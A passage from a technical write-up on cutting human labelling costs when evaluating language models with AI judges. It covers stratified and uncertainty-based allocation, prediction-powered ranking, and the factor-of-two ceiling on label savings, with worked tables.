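| Half learned, half uncertainty-based | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

Mixing learned and uncertainty-based quotas ranked pairs of models most accurately and picked the best model most often. It recovered slightly fewer of the true top three models than uncertainty-based quotas after a pilot, but the difference is small enough that some of it may be simulation noise.

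Fully learned quotas nearly doubled the squared error for "RTR + reranking" compared with proportional sampling, yet they identified it as the winner more reliably. The bias from Pooling may explain this. That bias inflates the estimated pass rate of strata whose pilot answers all pass, and the best system probably has more of those strata than its rivals. An evaluator could not count on the bias to favor the right system elsewhere.

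### Choosing questions on which the models differ

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (2012), derived the best sampling rule for comparing two models. Let Δ be the true difference between their average losses. The chance of choosing item x should be proportional to

√( expected value of (loss of A − loss of B − Δ)² )

This is the square-root rule from active statistical inference, with the difference between the models in place of the judge's error. When two classifiers give the same answer for an item, their losses are equal, so labeling that item does little to show which is better.

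In tests on spam filters, object recognizers and two regression tasks, the rule picked the better model as often as uniform sampling did, with 60% to 90% fewer labels. For comparing two models, simplified rules based only on how their predictions differed worked almost as well.

Two chatbots rarely give identical answers, so an evaluator has to use the judge's scores to predict where human labels will differ. In the example pool, suppose A and B differ only on the 20% of questions where the judge is unsure, and that A gets 50% of those right and B gets 40%. The table's figures apply when humans label the same questions for both models.

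| Share of labels on confident questions | A's own score, variance × labels | Difference, variance × labels per model | Chance of picking B with 100 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (proportional) | 0.066 | 0.078 | 24% |
| 53% (best for A's own score) | 0.045 | 0.033 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.137 | 0.017 | 6% |

The design in the last row picks the better model most reliably, even though it estimates A's score less precisely than 100 uniformly drawn labels with no judge. The remaining 10% of labels go to questions where the judge is confident, in case it has missed a difference between the models there.

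An evaluator can use the earlier methods to compare two models by treating the difference between the human labels for their answers as a single label, and the difference between the judge's scores as the prediction of that label. Each question then needs two human labels, unless a rater compares the two answers directly.

When there are many candidate models, the useful questions to label are those that separate the models still likely to be best. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces Select-LLM, which starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It picks the question on which the models most likely to be best differ most in their answers, gets a reference answer, and raises the probability of the models whose answers resemble it. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM needed 14.9%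 to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative to identify the best model every time.

Those savings may not carry over to human ratings, because people must label each model's answer separately, whereas software can score every candidate against one reference answer. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test human preferences or AI judges, and they do not guarantee that the chosen model is the best. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), Kay, Van Horn and colleagues used a similar idea for classifiers and reported savings of upwards of 70% over the previous best method. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) studies the same problem for a stream of incoming questions.

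### Choosing which models to compare

Platforms such as Chatbot Arena can also choose which two models a voter sees. Their rankings can be very uncertain even with many votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, where the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

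In their method, PP-Rank, users supply prompts from a fixed distribution, and the platform chooses a pair of models to answer each one. The choice can depend on the prompt and on all earlier votes, as long as every pair keeps some minimum chance of selection. The usual target is a set of Bradley–Terry scores, which give model i a probability of beating model j of

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of i − score of j)))

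An AI judge predicts the votes for every pair on a large set of prompts without human votes. Let g(v) measure how far a vote v, real or predicted, is from the probability that the scores imply. PP-Rank looks for the scores that make this sum zero:

(average over prompts without votes of Σ λ g(predicted vote), summed over pairs) + (average over human votes of {g(vote) − λ g(predicted vote)} / π)

Here π is the probability that the platform chose that pair. The first part uses the judge's predictions, and the second corrects them with human votes, as in PPI. Each pair can have its own correction weight λ, so a judge that is poor at comparing two models has little influence on that comparison. In large samples, the best weights give scores whose total variance is no higher than that of the human-only version.

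The Bradley–Terry model is often wrong, for instance when one model wins at coding and loses at writing. When it is, PP-Rank estimates the best-fitting scores for the fixed distribution of prompts, counting every pair equally no matter how often the platform shows it. If PP-Rank did not divide by π, frequently shown pairs would count more, and two platforms with the same users could reach different rankings however many votes they collected.

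PP-Rank also gives each model a range of possible ranks. If the sample size is fixed in advance and large, every range contains its model's true rank with at least the stated probability. Human voting has to continue however good the judge is. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing people a pair falls to zero and their votes are noisy, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can converge at the usual speed.

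The main experiments ranked ten models using 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts scored by an ensemble of ten AI judges. When the goal was to identify the best model, sampling pairs uniformly certified the correct model in 38% of trials. Concentrating on pairs that included a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judges' predictions raised it to 74%.

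In another test, where the platform favored the five leading models, the judges' predictions reduced the squared error of the scores by 35.6%, about as much as collecting 1.55 times as many votes would. But the share of trials that recovered the exact ranking rose only from 28.6% to 35.7%.

Sargent and colleagues also tried four rules for choosing pairs. Under each rule, the lowest coverage of PP-Rank's 90% intervals for differences between models was 87 to 88%. For PPI with a tuned λ and no weighting by π, the lowest coverage was 86% under a nearly uniform rule but between 0 and 17% under the other three.

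The votes in these experiments came from a reward model, a program that scores responses, rather than from people. AI judges can probably predict its votes more easily than those of individual people, so the gains from using the judges may be smaller in practice.

A separate simulation used the judge to reduce how often the platform had to run expensive models. At about the same precision, the cost of running models fell by 52.6% with a judge that knew the true preference probabilities. It fell by 14.3% with a judge whose predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with those probabilities.

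*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* adaptively selects single outputs for human review. Its algorithm concentrates on the leading candidates, sends humans the cases where the judge is least reliable, and stops once the confidence intervals separate the winner from the rest. In simulations, its review rule cost 48 to 50% less in total than uniform reviewing. In support-ticket classification, the algorithm found the best model in all 40 trials with about 90% lower review costs. The paper also proves that judge scores alone cannot reliably identify the winner when the judge's bias differs between candidates.

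### Testing a design on its decision

A team that replays an old evaluation to test a design can count wrong decisions instead of measuring the error in each score. Liu and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the purpose: for a deployment choice, how often the design picks the best system; for a shortlist, how much of the true top three it recovers; and for a leaderboard, how many pairs of systems it puts in the wrong order.

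The replay should share questions between systems the way the planned evaluation will, because drawing questions separately for each system reversed which quotas gave the better pairwise order. It should also use the planned number of labels. At 100 labels per system, Liu and colleagues' two designs without a pilot differed by four percentage points in how often they picked the winner, but at 350 both picked it more than 99% of the time.

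## Can selective labeling beat the factor-of-two ceiling?

Selective labeling can beat the ceiling in principle, because the theorem behind it covers only uniform sampling. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge is no more accurate than the model. Under uniform sampling, the label-saving factor cannot exceed 1.8. With the best possible allocation it can reach 9, but only if the judge is never wrong on the items it scores confidently. In this example, a 3% error rate on those items brings the factor below 2. In tests with real judges, the factors above 2 have come from judges more accurate than the evaluated model, a case the ceiling does not cover.

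### What the theorem assumes

Dorner and colleagues presented the theorem at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and revised the paper in January 2026. It applies when human labels and judge verdicts are both pass or fail and the evaluator draws the labeled items uniformly. Let a be the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label, and b the model's true score. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

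then the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and labels is at most 0.5. The label-saving factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), is therefore at most 2, however many outputs the judge scores.

Many judges of strong models meet this condition. A judge that passed every output would agree with humans at rate b, the share of outputs that are good. Any judge that agrees with humans no more often than that satisfies a ≤ b. If a model is right 95% of the time, the ceiling applies even to a judge that agrees with humans 94% of the time.

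High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose b is 0.9 and the judge passes a random 90% of outputs. It agrees with humans 82% of the time and its average score is right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels, so the factor is 1. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. They also show that a judge with some ability to tell good outputs from bad ones can have a factor above 2 only if it passes more than half of the good outputs and fails more than half of the bad ones.

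The ceiling rises when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes, the factor could reach 4 under uniform sampling.

### Why the correlation is limited

Each time a real judge fails an output that the rubber stamp would pass, it gains an agreement with humans if the output is bad and loses one if the output is good. So if the judge has no more agreements overall than the rubber stamp, at least half of the outputs it fails must be good. Since it also agrees with humans at least half the time overall, at least half of the outputs it passes must be good too.

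Let r be the share of good outputs among those with a given verdict, so r is at least ½ for both verdicts. Within each verdict, the labels still have a variance of r(1 − r), which the judge cannot explain. Because r is at least ½, r(1 − r) is at least (1 − r)/2. The average of 1 − r over the pool is the model's error rate, 1 − b, so the unexplained variance is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance of the labels is b(1 − b), which gives

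label-saving factor ≤ b(1 − b) / ((1 − b)/2) = 2b

This is below 2 for any model that makes mistakes. The factor equals 2b when every output the judge passes is good and exactly half of those it fails are good.

Dorner and colleagues prove the pass/fail case with calculus, but their proof for graded scores is close to this argument. They first recalibrate the judge's scores so that r is the true share of good outputs at each score. If the judge then passed outputs at random with probability r, it would agree with humans with probability r² + (1 − r)², or 1 − 2r(1 − r). They call the average of this probability soft agreement. When soft agreement is at most b, the average of r(1 − r) is at least (1 − b)/2 and the factor is at most 2b, as before. This version covers PPI but not every unbiased estimator.

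A better estimator cannot raise the ceiling for pass/fail labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the lowest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can have when the evaluator labels items at random. The estimator that attains it estimates the average human label for each verdict and uses that average in place of the raw verdict. For an evaluator who already uses this estimator, the remaining options are a better judge, more information about each item, or a different sampling design.

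### What unequal allocation changes

Dorner and colleagues write that "our results pertain to uniform sampling rather than more sophisticated sampling strategies". They expected that stratified PPI might do somewhat better, but did not calculate by how much. The following derivation, which is not theirs, keeps their condition and assumes a very large pool and an evaluator who knows r for each verdict.

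With the best allocation, the variance times the number of labels is the square of the average of √(r(1 − r)). Because r is at least ½ for both verdicts, √(r(1 − r)) is at least 1 − r, so its average is at least 1 − b. The factor is therefore limited to

b(1 − b) / (1 − b)² = b/(1 − b)

The same limit holds for graded scores whose soft agreement is no higher than b.

| Model's true score, b | Highest factor, uniform sampling (2b) | Highest factor, best allocation (b/(1 − b)) |
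|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 19 |

For b = 0.9, the judge that reaches both limits passes 80% of the outputs, all of them good, and fails the other 20%, half of them good. Only the failed outputs are still uncertain, and uniform sampling puts a fifth of the labels on them. Putting every label on them, which is the best allocation, gives five times as many useful labels and raises the factor from 1.8 to 9.

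With such a judge, only unequal allocation can exceed a factor of 2, and only if the model scores above two thirds. Proportional strata based on that judge's score never exceed 2, because they leave the same unexplained variance as PPI.

Improving the judge also helps more when the allocation is unequal. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the two limits become 2b/ε and b/(ε²(1 − b)). Halving the judge's mistakes therefore doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

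### How hidden mistakes remove the gain

The example pool meets the theorem's condition exactly. If the judge passes the confident items and fails the unsure ones, it agrees with humans on 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 88.4% of the items, which is also the model's true score. The ceiling of two therefore applies to uniform sampling from this pool, and the best allocation exceeds it with a factor of 2.28.

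That result depends on the 2% of confident items the model got wrong. The table varies this hidden error rate and leaves the rest of the pool unchanged. The last column is for an evaluator who doesn't know the rate, assumes it is zero, and spreads half the labels uniformly as a precaution.

| Hidden error rate, confident items | Share of the model's failures that the judge passes | Uniform sampling (PPI) | Best allocation | Half uniform, rate assumed zero |
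|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.80 | 9.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.78 | 5.77 | 4.96 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 1.73 | 3.81 | 3.78 |
| 1% | 7% | 1.66 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
| 2% | 14% | 1.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| 3% | 19% | 1.48 | 1.94 | 1.72 |
| 5% | 29% | 1.37 | 1.60 | 1.30 |

The best factor falls steeply because allocation depends on standard deviations. An error rate of only 0.1% gives the confident items a standard deviation of 3.2%. Because these items make up four fifths of the pool, they then need 20% of the labels, compared with none when the error rate is zero.

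An evaluator cannot easily find out which row applies. Even 100 checks without a mistake are consistent with a mistake rate of 3%, so the best factor could be anywhere from 9 to 1.94. Without a uniform share, planning for too low a rate can also give a worse result than PPI with uniform sampling. For example, if the evaluator plans for 0.1% and the true rate is 2%, the factor is 1.37.

The half-uniform design exceeds the factor-of-two ceiling at every hidden error rate up to 2%, and an evaluator can do this without knowing or estimating the judge's error rates. It works only if the judge gives low scores to most of the model's failures.

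### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

Hidden mistakes are likely when the judge and the evaluated model are similar. Suppose both are right 90% of the time on a test of yes/no questions. The judge answers each question itself and passes the model's answer if the two match. Their answers also match when both are wrong, so the mistakes hidden in the passed group are exactly the ones the two models share.

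The next table shows how the factors depend on this overlap. The evaluator knows the error rates and uses only whether the two answers match.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Questions both get wrong | Uniform sampling | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0% | 1.80 | 9.00 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 1.42 | 1.76 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 1.18 | 1.26 |

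Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found the two positive correlations, the first among ten open-weight judges and the second among three frontier models. They measured errors in judging pairs of responses, so the errors of a judge and the model it evaluates could overlap more or less than this. But at either correlation, even the best allocation gains less than a factor of two. The judge does better when there are more than two possible answers, because when it and the model are both wrong, their answers often differ, and the judge then correctly fails the model's answer.

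Dorner and colleagues analyze an extreme form of overlap, in which the evaluated model is right on every yes/no question that the judge gets right, and on some others. They cite research showing that real classifiers come close to this pattern, with the better one usually right wherever the weaker one is. In the extreme case, the factor under uniform sampling is at most 1.125, and unequal allocation adds little. For example, if the judge is right 75% of the time and the model 90%, the factor is 1.02 under uniform sampling and 1.2 with the best allocation.

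The judge is unhelpful here because every output it marks "fail" is good, and all the model's real failures are among the outputs it passes. The evaluator has to search for them there, with no further help from the verdicts.

### Tests on MMLU and other benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor under uniform sampling for many pairs of judge and evaluated model. On MMLU, the factor for pass/fail verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot responses, the factor for GPT-4's verdicts came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

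When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave each MMLU answer a graded score, the probability that it was right, the factor rose for every evaluated model. It stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

The paper also tests stratification, because a judge that is weaker than the model overall might still be stronger on some subjects, where the theorem's condition would fail. It treats each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a stratum and calculates the highest factor within each one.

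| Judge | Evaluated model | Subjects with a factor above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (stronger) | 0 of 57 |
| Claude | GPT-4 (weaker) | 6 of 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (weaker) | 1 of 57 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, most subjects had a higher factor than the test as a whole, but none exceeded 2. Dorner and colleagues conclude that for frontier models, stratified PPI rarely improves on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

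That conclusion doesn't establish a limit on selective labeling. The factor within a subject compares a judge-corrected estimate with human labels alone on the same subject. It deliberately leaves out the gain from forming strata, and also leaves out any gain from giving some strata more labels. In the example pool, with one stratum for each of the judge's two scores, this factor would be 1 in both strata because the judge's score doesn't vary within either. The factor for the whole design would still be 2.28.

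Subjects also differ from the score groups that Liu and colleagues used as strata in their experiments. Each subject mixes questions on which the judge is confident with questions on which it is uncertain, so an evaluator could still direct labels to the uncertain ones within a subject. The test also covers only multiple-choice questions and models from 2024.

### Combined savings on human preferences

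Liu and colleagues provide newer figures. They separately report the gain from stratifying by score and the further change from allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives the whole design's factor relative to uniformly drawn human labels.

The best result on the preference pools was for HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores. Removing the strata multiplied the squared error by 1.622, and uncertainty-based allocation multiplied it by 0.929, so the combined factor was 1.622/0.929 = 1.75. The other seven combinations of target and judge had factors between 1.07 and 1.47. With 100 labels instead of 504, the HelpSteer3 factor fell to 1.60.

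A better allocation rule alone would not have raised the factor to 2 on these pools. With the same strata and the best allocation, computed from the full set of human labels, the HelpSteer3 factor would have been 1.82, and no other combination would have passed 1.6.

The theorem does not strictly apply to these pools, because the labels include ties or shares of several votes. The usual condition would also be hard to meet in an even contest, where b is close to one half and almost any useful judge agrees with humans more often than that. What limits the factor is how well a judge can predict people's choices. If each side wins half the time and the judge is equally reliable about both, the factor under uniform sampling is

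1 / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

The judge needs to agree with individual labels 85% of the time to reach a factor of 2. GPT-5.2's 68.34% agreement in Xu and Sun's test would give a factor of only 1.16. Labeling a larger share of the items with one verdict than the other adds nothing in this case, because the labels vary equally under both verdicts.

The judges in these experiments were open-weight models with 24 and 27 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do better, though not on the part of the labels that reflects personal taste.

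### Combined savings on AttributedQA

On AttributedQA the same calculation gives much larger factors, up to 5.4 for the system RTR-2. The table compares six of the 19 systems at 250 labels each. The human scores come from *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset. The third column gives the highest factor that proportional strata could reach if the judge met the theorem's condition. For the two systems below 50%, this column counts unsupported answers as successes, because otherwise the condition could not hold.

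| System | Human score | Limit under the theorem's condition | Proportional score strata | With uncertainty-based allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 26.0% | 1.48 | 2.74 | 5.43 |
| Post-7 | 47.4% | 1.05 | 2.96 | 4.40 |
| RTR-9 | 58.7% | 1.17 | 2.10 | 2.69 |
| RTR-12 | 63.3% | 1.27 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| RTR-10 | 65.5% | 1.31 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| RTR + reranking | 71.4% | 1.43 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

Proportional strata exceed the limit in every row and for the other 13 systems, so the judge did not meet the theorem's condition on any of the 19. For example, humans found only 26% of RTR-2's answers supported. Soft agreement after recalibration is never below 50%, so it must be higher than the system's score. Counting unsupported answers as successes raises that score to 74%, but the factor of 2.74 implies a soft agreement of about 86%, so the judge is still more accurate than the system.

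This is not surprising, because the judge has an easier task than the systems. A system must find a passage in Wikipedia and answer a question from it. RTR-2 does this with BM25, a keyword-matching search method, and answers from the top result alone. The judge, AutoAIS, only has to decide whether a given passage supports a given answer, and its developers trained it on large datasets for that kind of decision. Dorner and colleagues list an easier judging task and plentiful training data for a specialized judge as ways to exceed a factor of 2 at the frontier.

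The figure of 5.4 is also inflated because the pool is finite and a quarter of it is labeled. In a much larger pool, the same split of labels would give RTR-2 a factor of about 4.4. The factor is 3.9 with 50 labels, where the required minimum of two per stratum takes up a larger share of the labels.

At that smaller budget, 14 of the 19 systems have a factor above 2 with uncertainty-based allocation. The same 14 also exceed 2 with proportional strata, so none of them needed unequal allocation. The five systems that stay below 2 are the five with the highest human scores, so the savings are smallest for the best systems, even though the judge meets the theorem's condition on none of them.

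The best system, "RTR + reranking", comes closest to meeting the condition. Its soft agreement works out to about 72%, just above its score of 71.4%, so it is the closest case in the data to a frontier evaluation. Uncertainty-based allocation lowered its factor from 1.48 to 0.98, which is slightly worse than using no judge.

The way this system chooses passages may explain the result. Bohnet and colleagues report that it retrieves 50 passages and keeps the one with the highest AutoAIS score, so the judge in the evaluation is also part of the system. "Post + reranking", the other system that uncertainty-based allocation harmed badly, chooses passages the same way. Picking the highest of 50 scores favors passages that the judge overrates, so some of its most confident scores are mistakes. For this reason, Bohnet and colleagues do not report AutoAIS scores for either system. An evaluator should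 expect the same problem whenever developers have used the judge to train the system or select its outputs.

AutoAIS also shows why a judge that ranks systems well may still save few labels. Bohnet and colleagues found that its average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores across systems, but that the correlation across a single system's answers was much lower and varied between systems. The label-saving factor depends on the correlation across a single system's answers.

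### The ceiling for comparing two versions of an agent

A team deciding whether to release a new version needs the difference between two scores, and a judge may help less with a difference than with a single score. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the relationship for two versions that attempt the same tasks. Let c be the correlation between the versions' outcomes across tasks, and e the correlation between the judge's errors on the two versions. If the judge is equally accurate on both and the variances match, then

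(factor for the difference − 1) = (factor for one score − 1) × (1 − c)/(1 − e)

Two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so c tends to be high. If c = 0.7 and the judge's errors on the two versions are uncorrelated, a judge that reaches the ceiling of 2 for each version's score has a factor of only 1.3 for the difference between the scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, because some tasks are hard to judge whichever version attempts them, the factor is 1.5.

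The measured gain was even smaller. Li found that with 80 labeled tasks, using the judge narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.11.

Li also tested whether judges miss more failures when the agent is more capable. Three language-model judges reviewed code patches from 35 public submissions that used the same agent software with different models and settings. Each submission had attempted the same 250 real software issues, and automated tests determined which patches failed. The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, even after accounting for differences between tasks. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. The follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it does not show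 that the pattern holds for other tasks.

False acceptance, the second column of the table of hidden error rates, is the share of failures that the judge passes. A more capable model raises the limit b/(1 − b), but if the judge also accepts more of that model's failures, the factor an evaluator can reach falls further below the limit.
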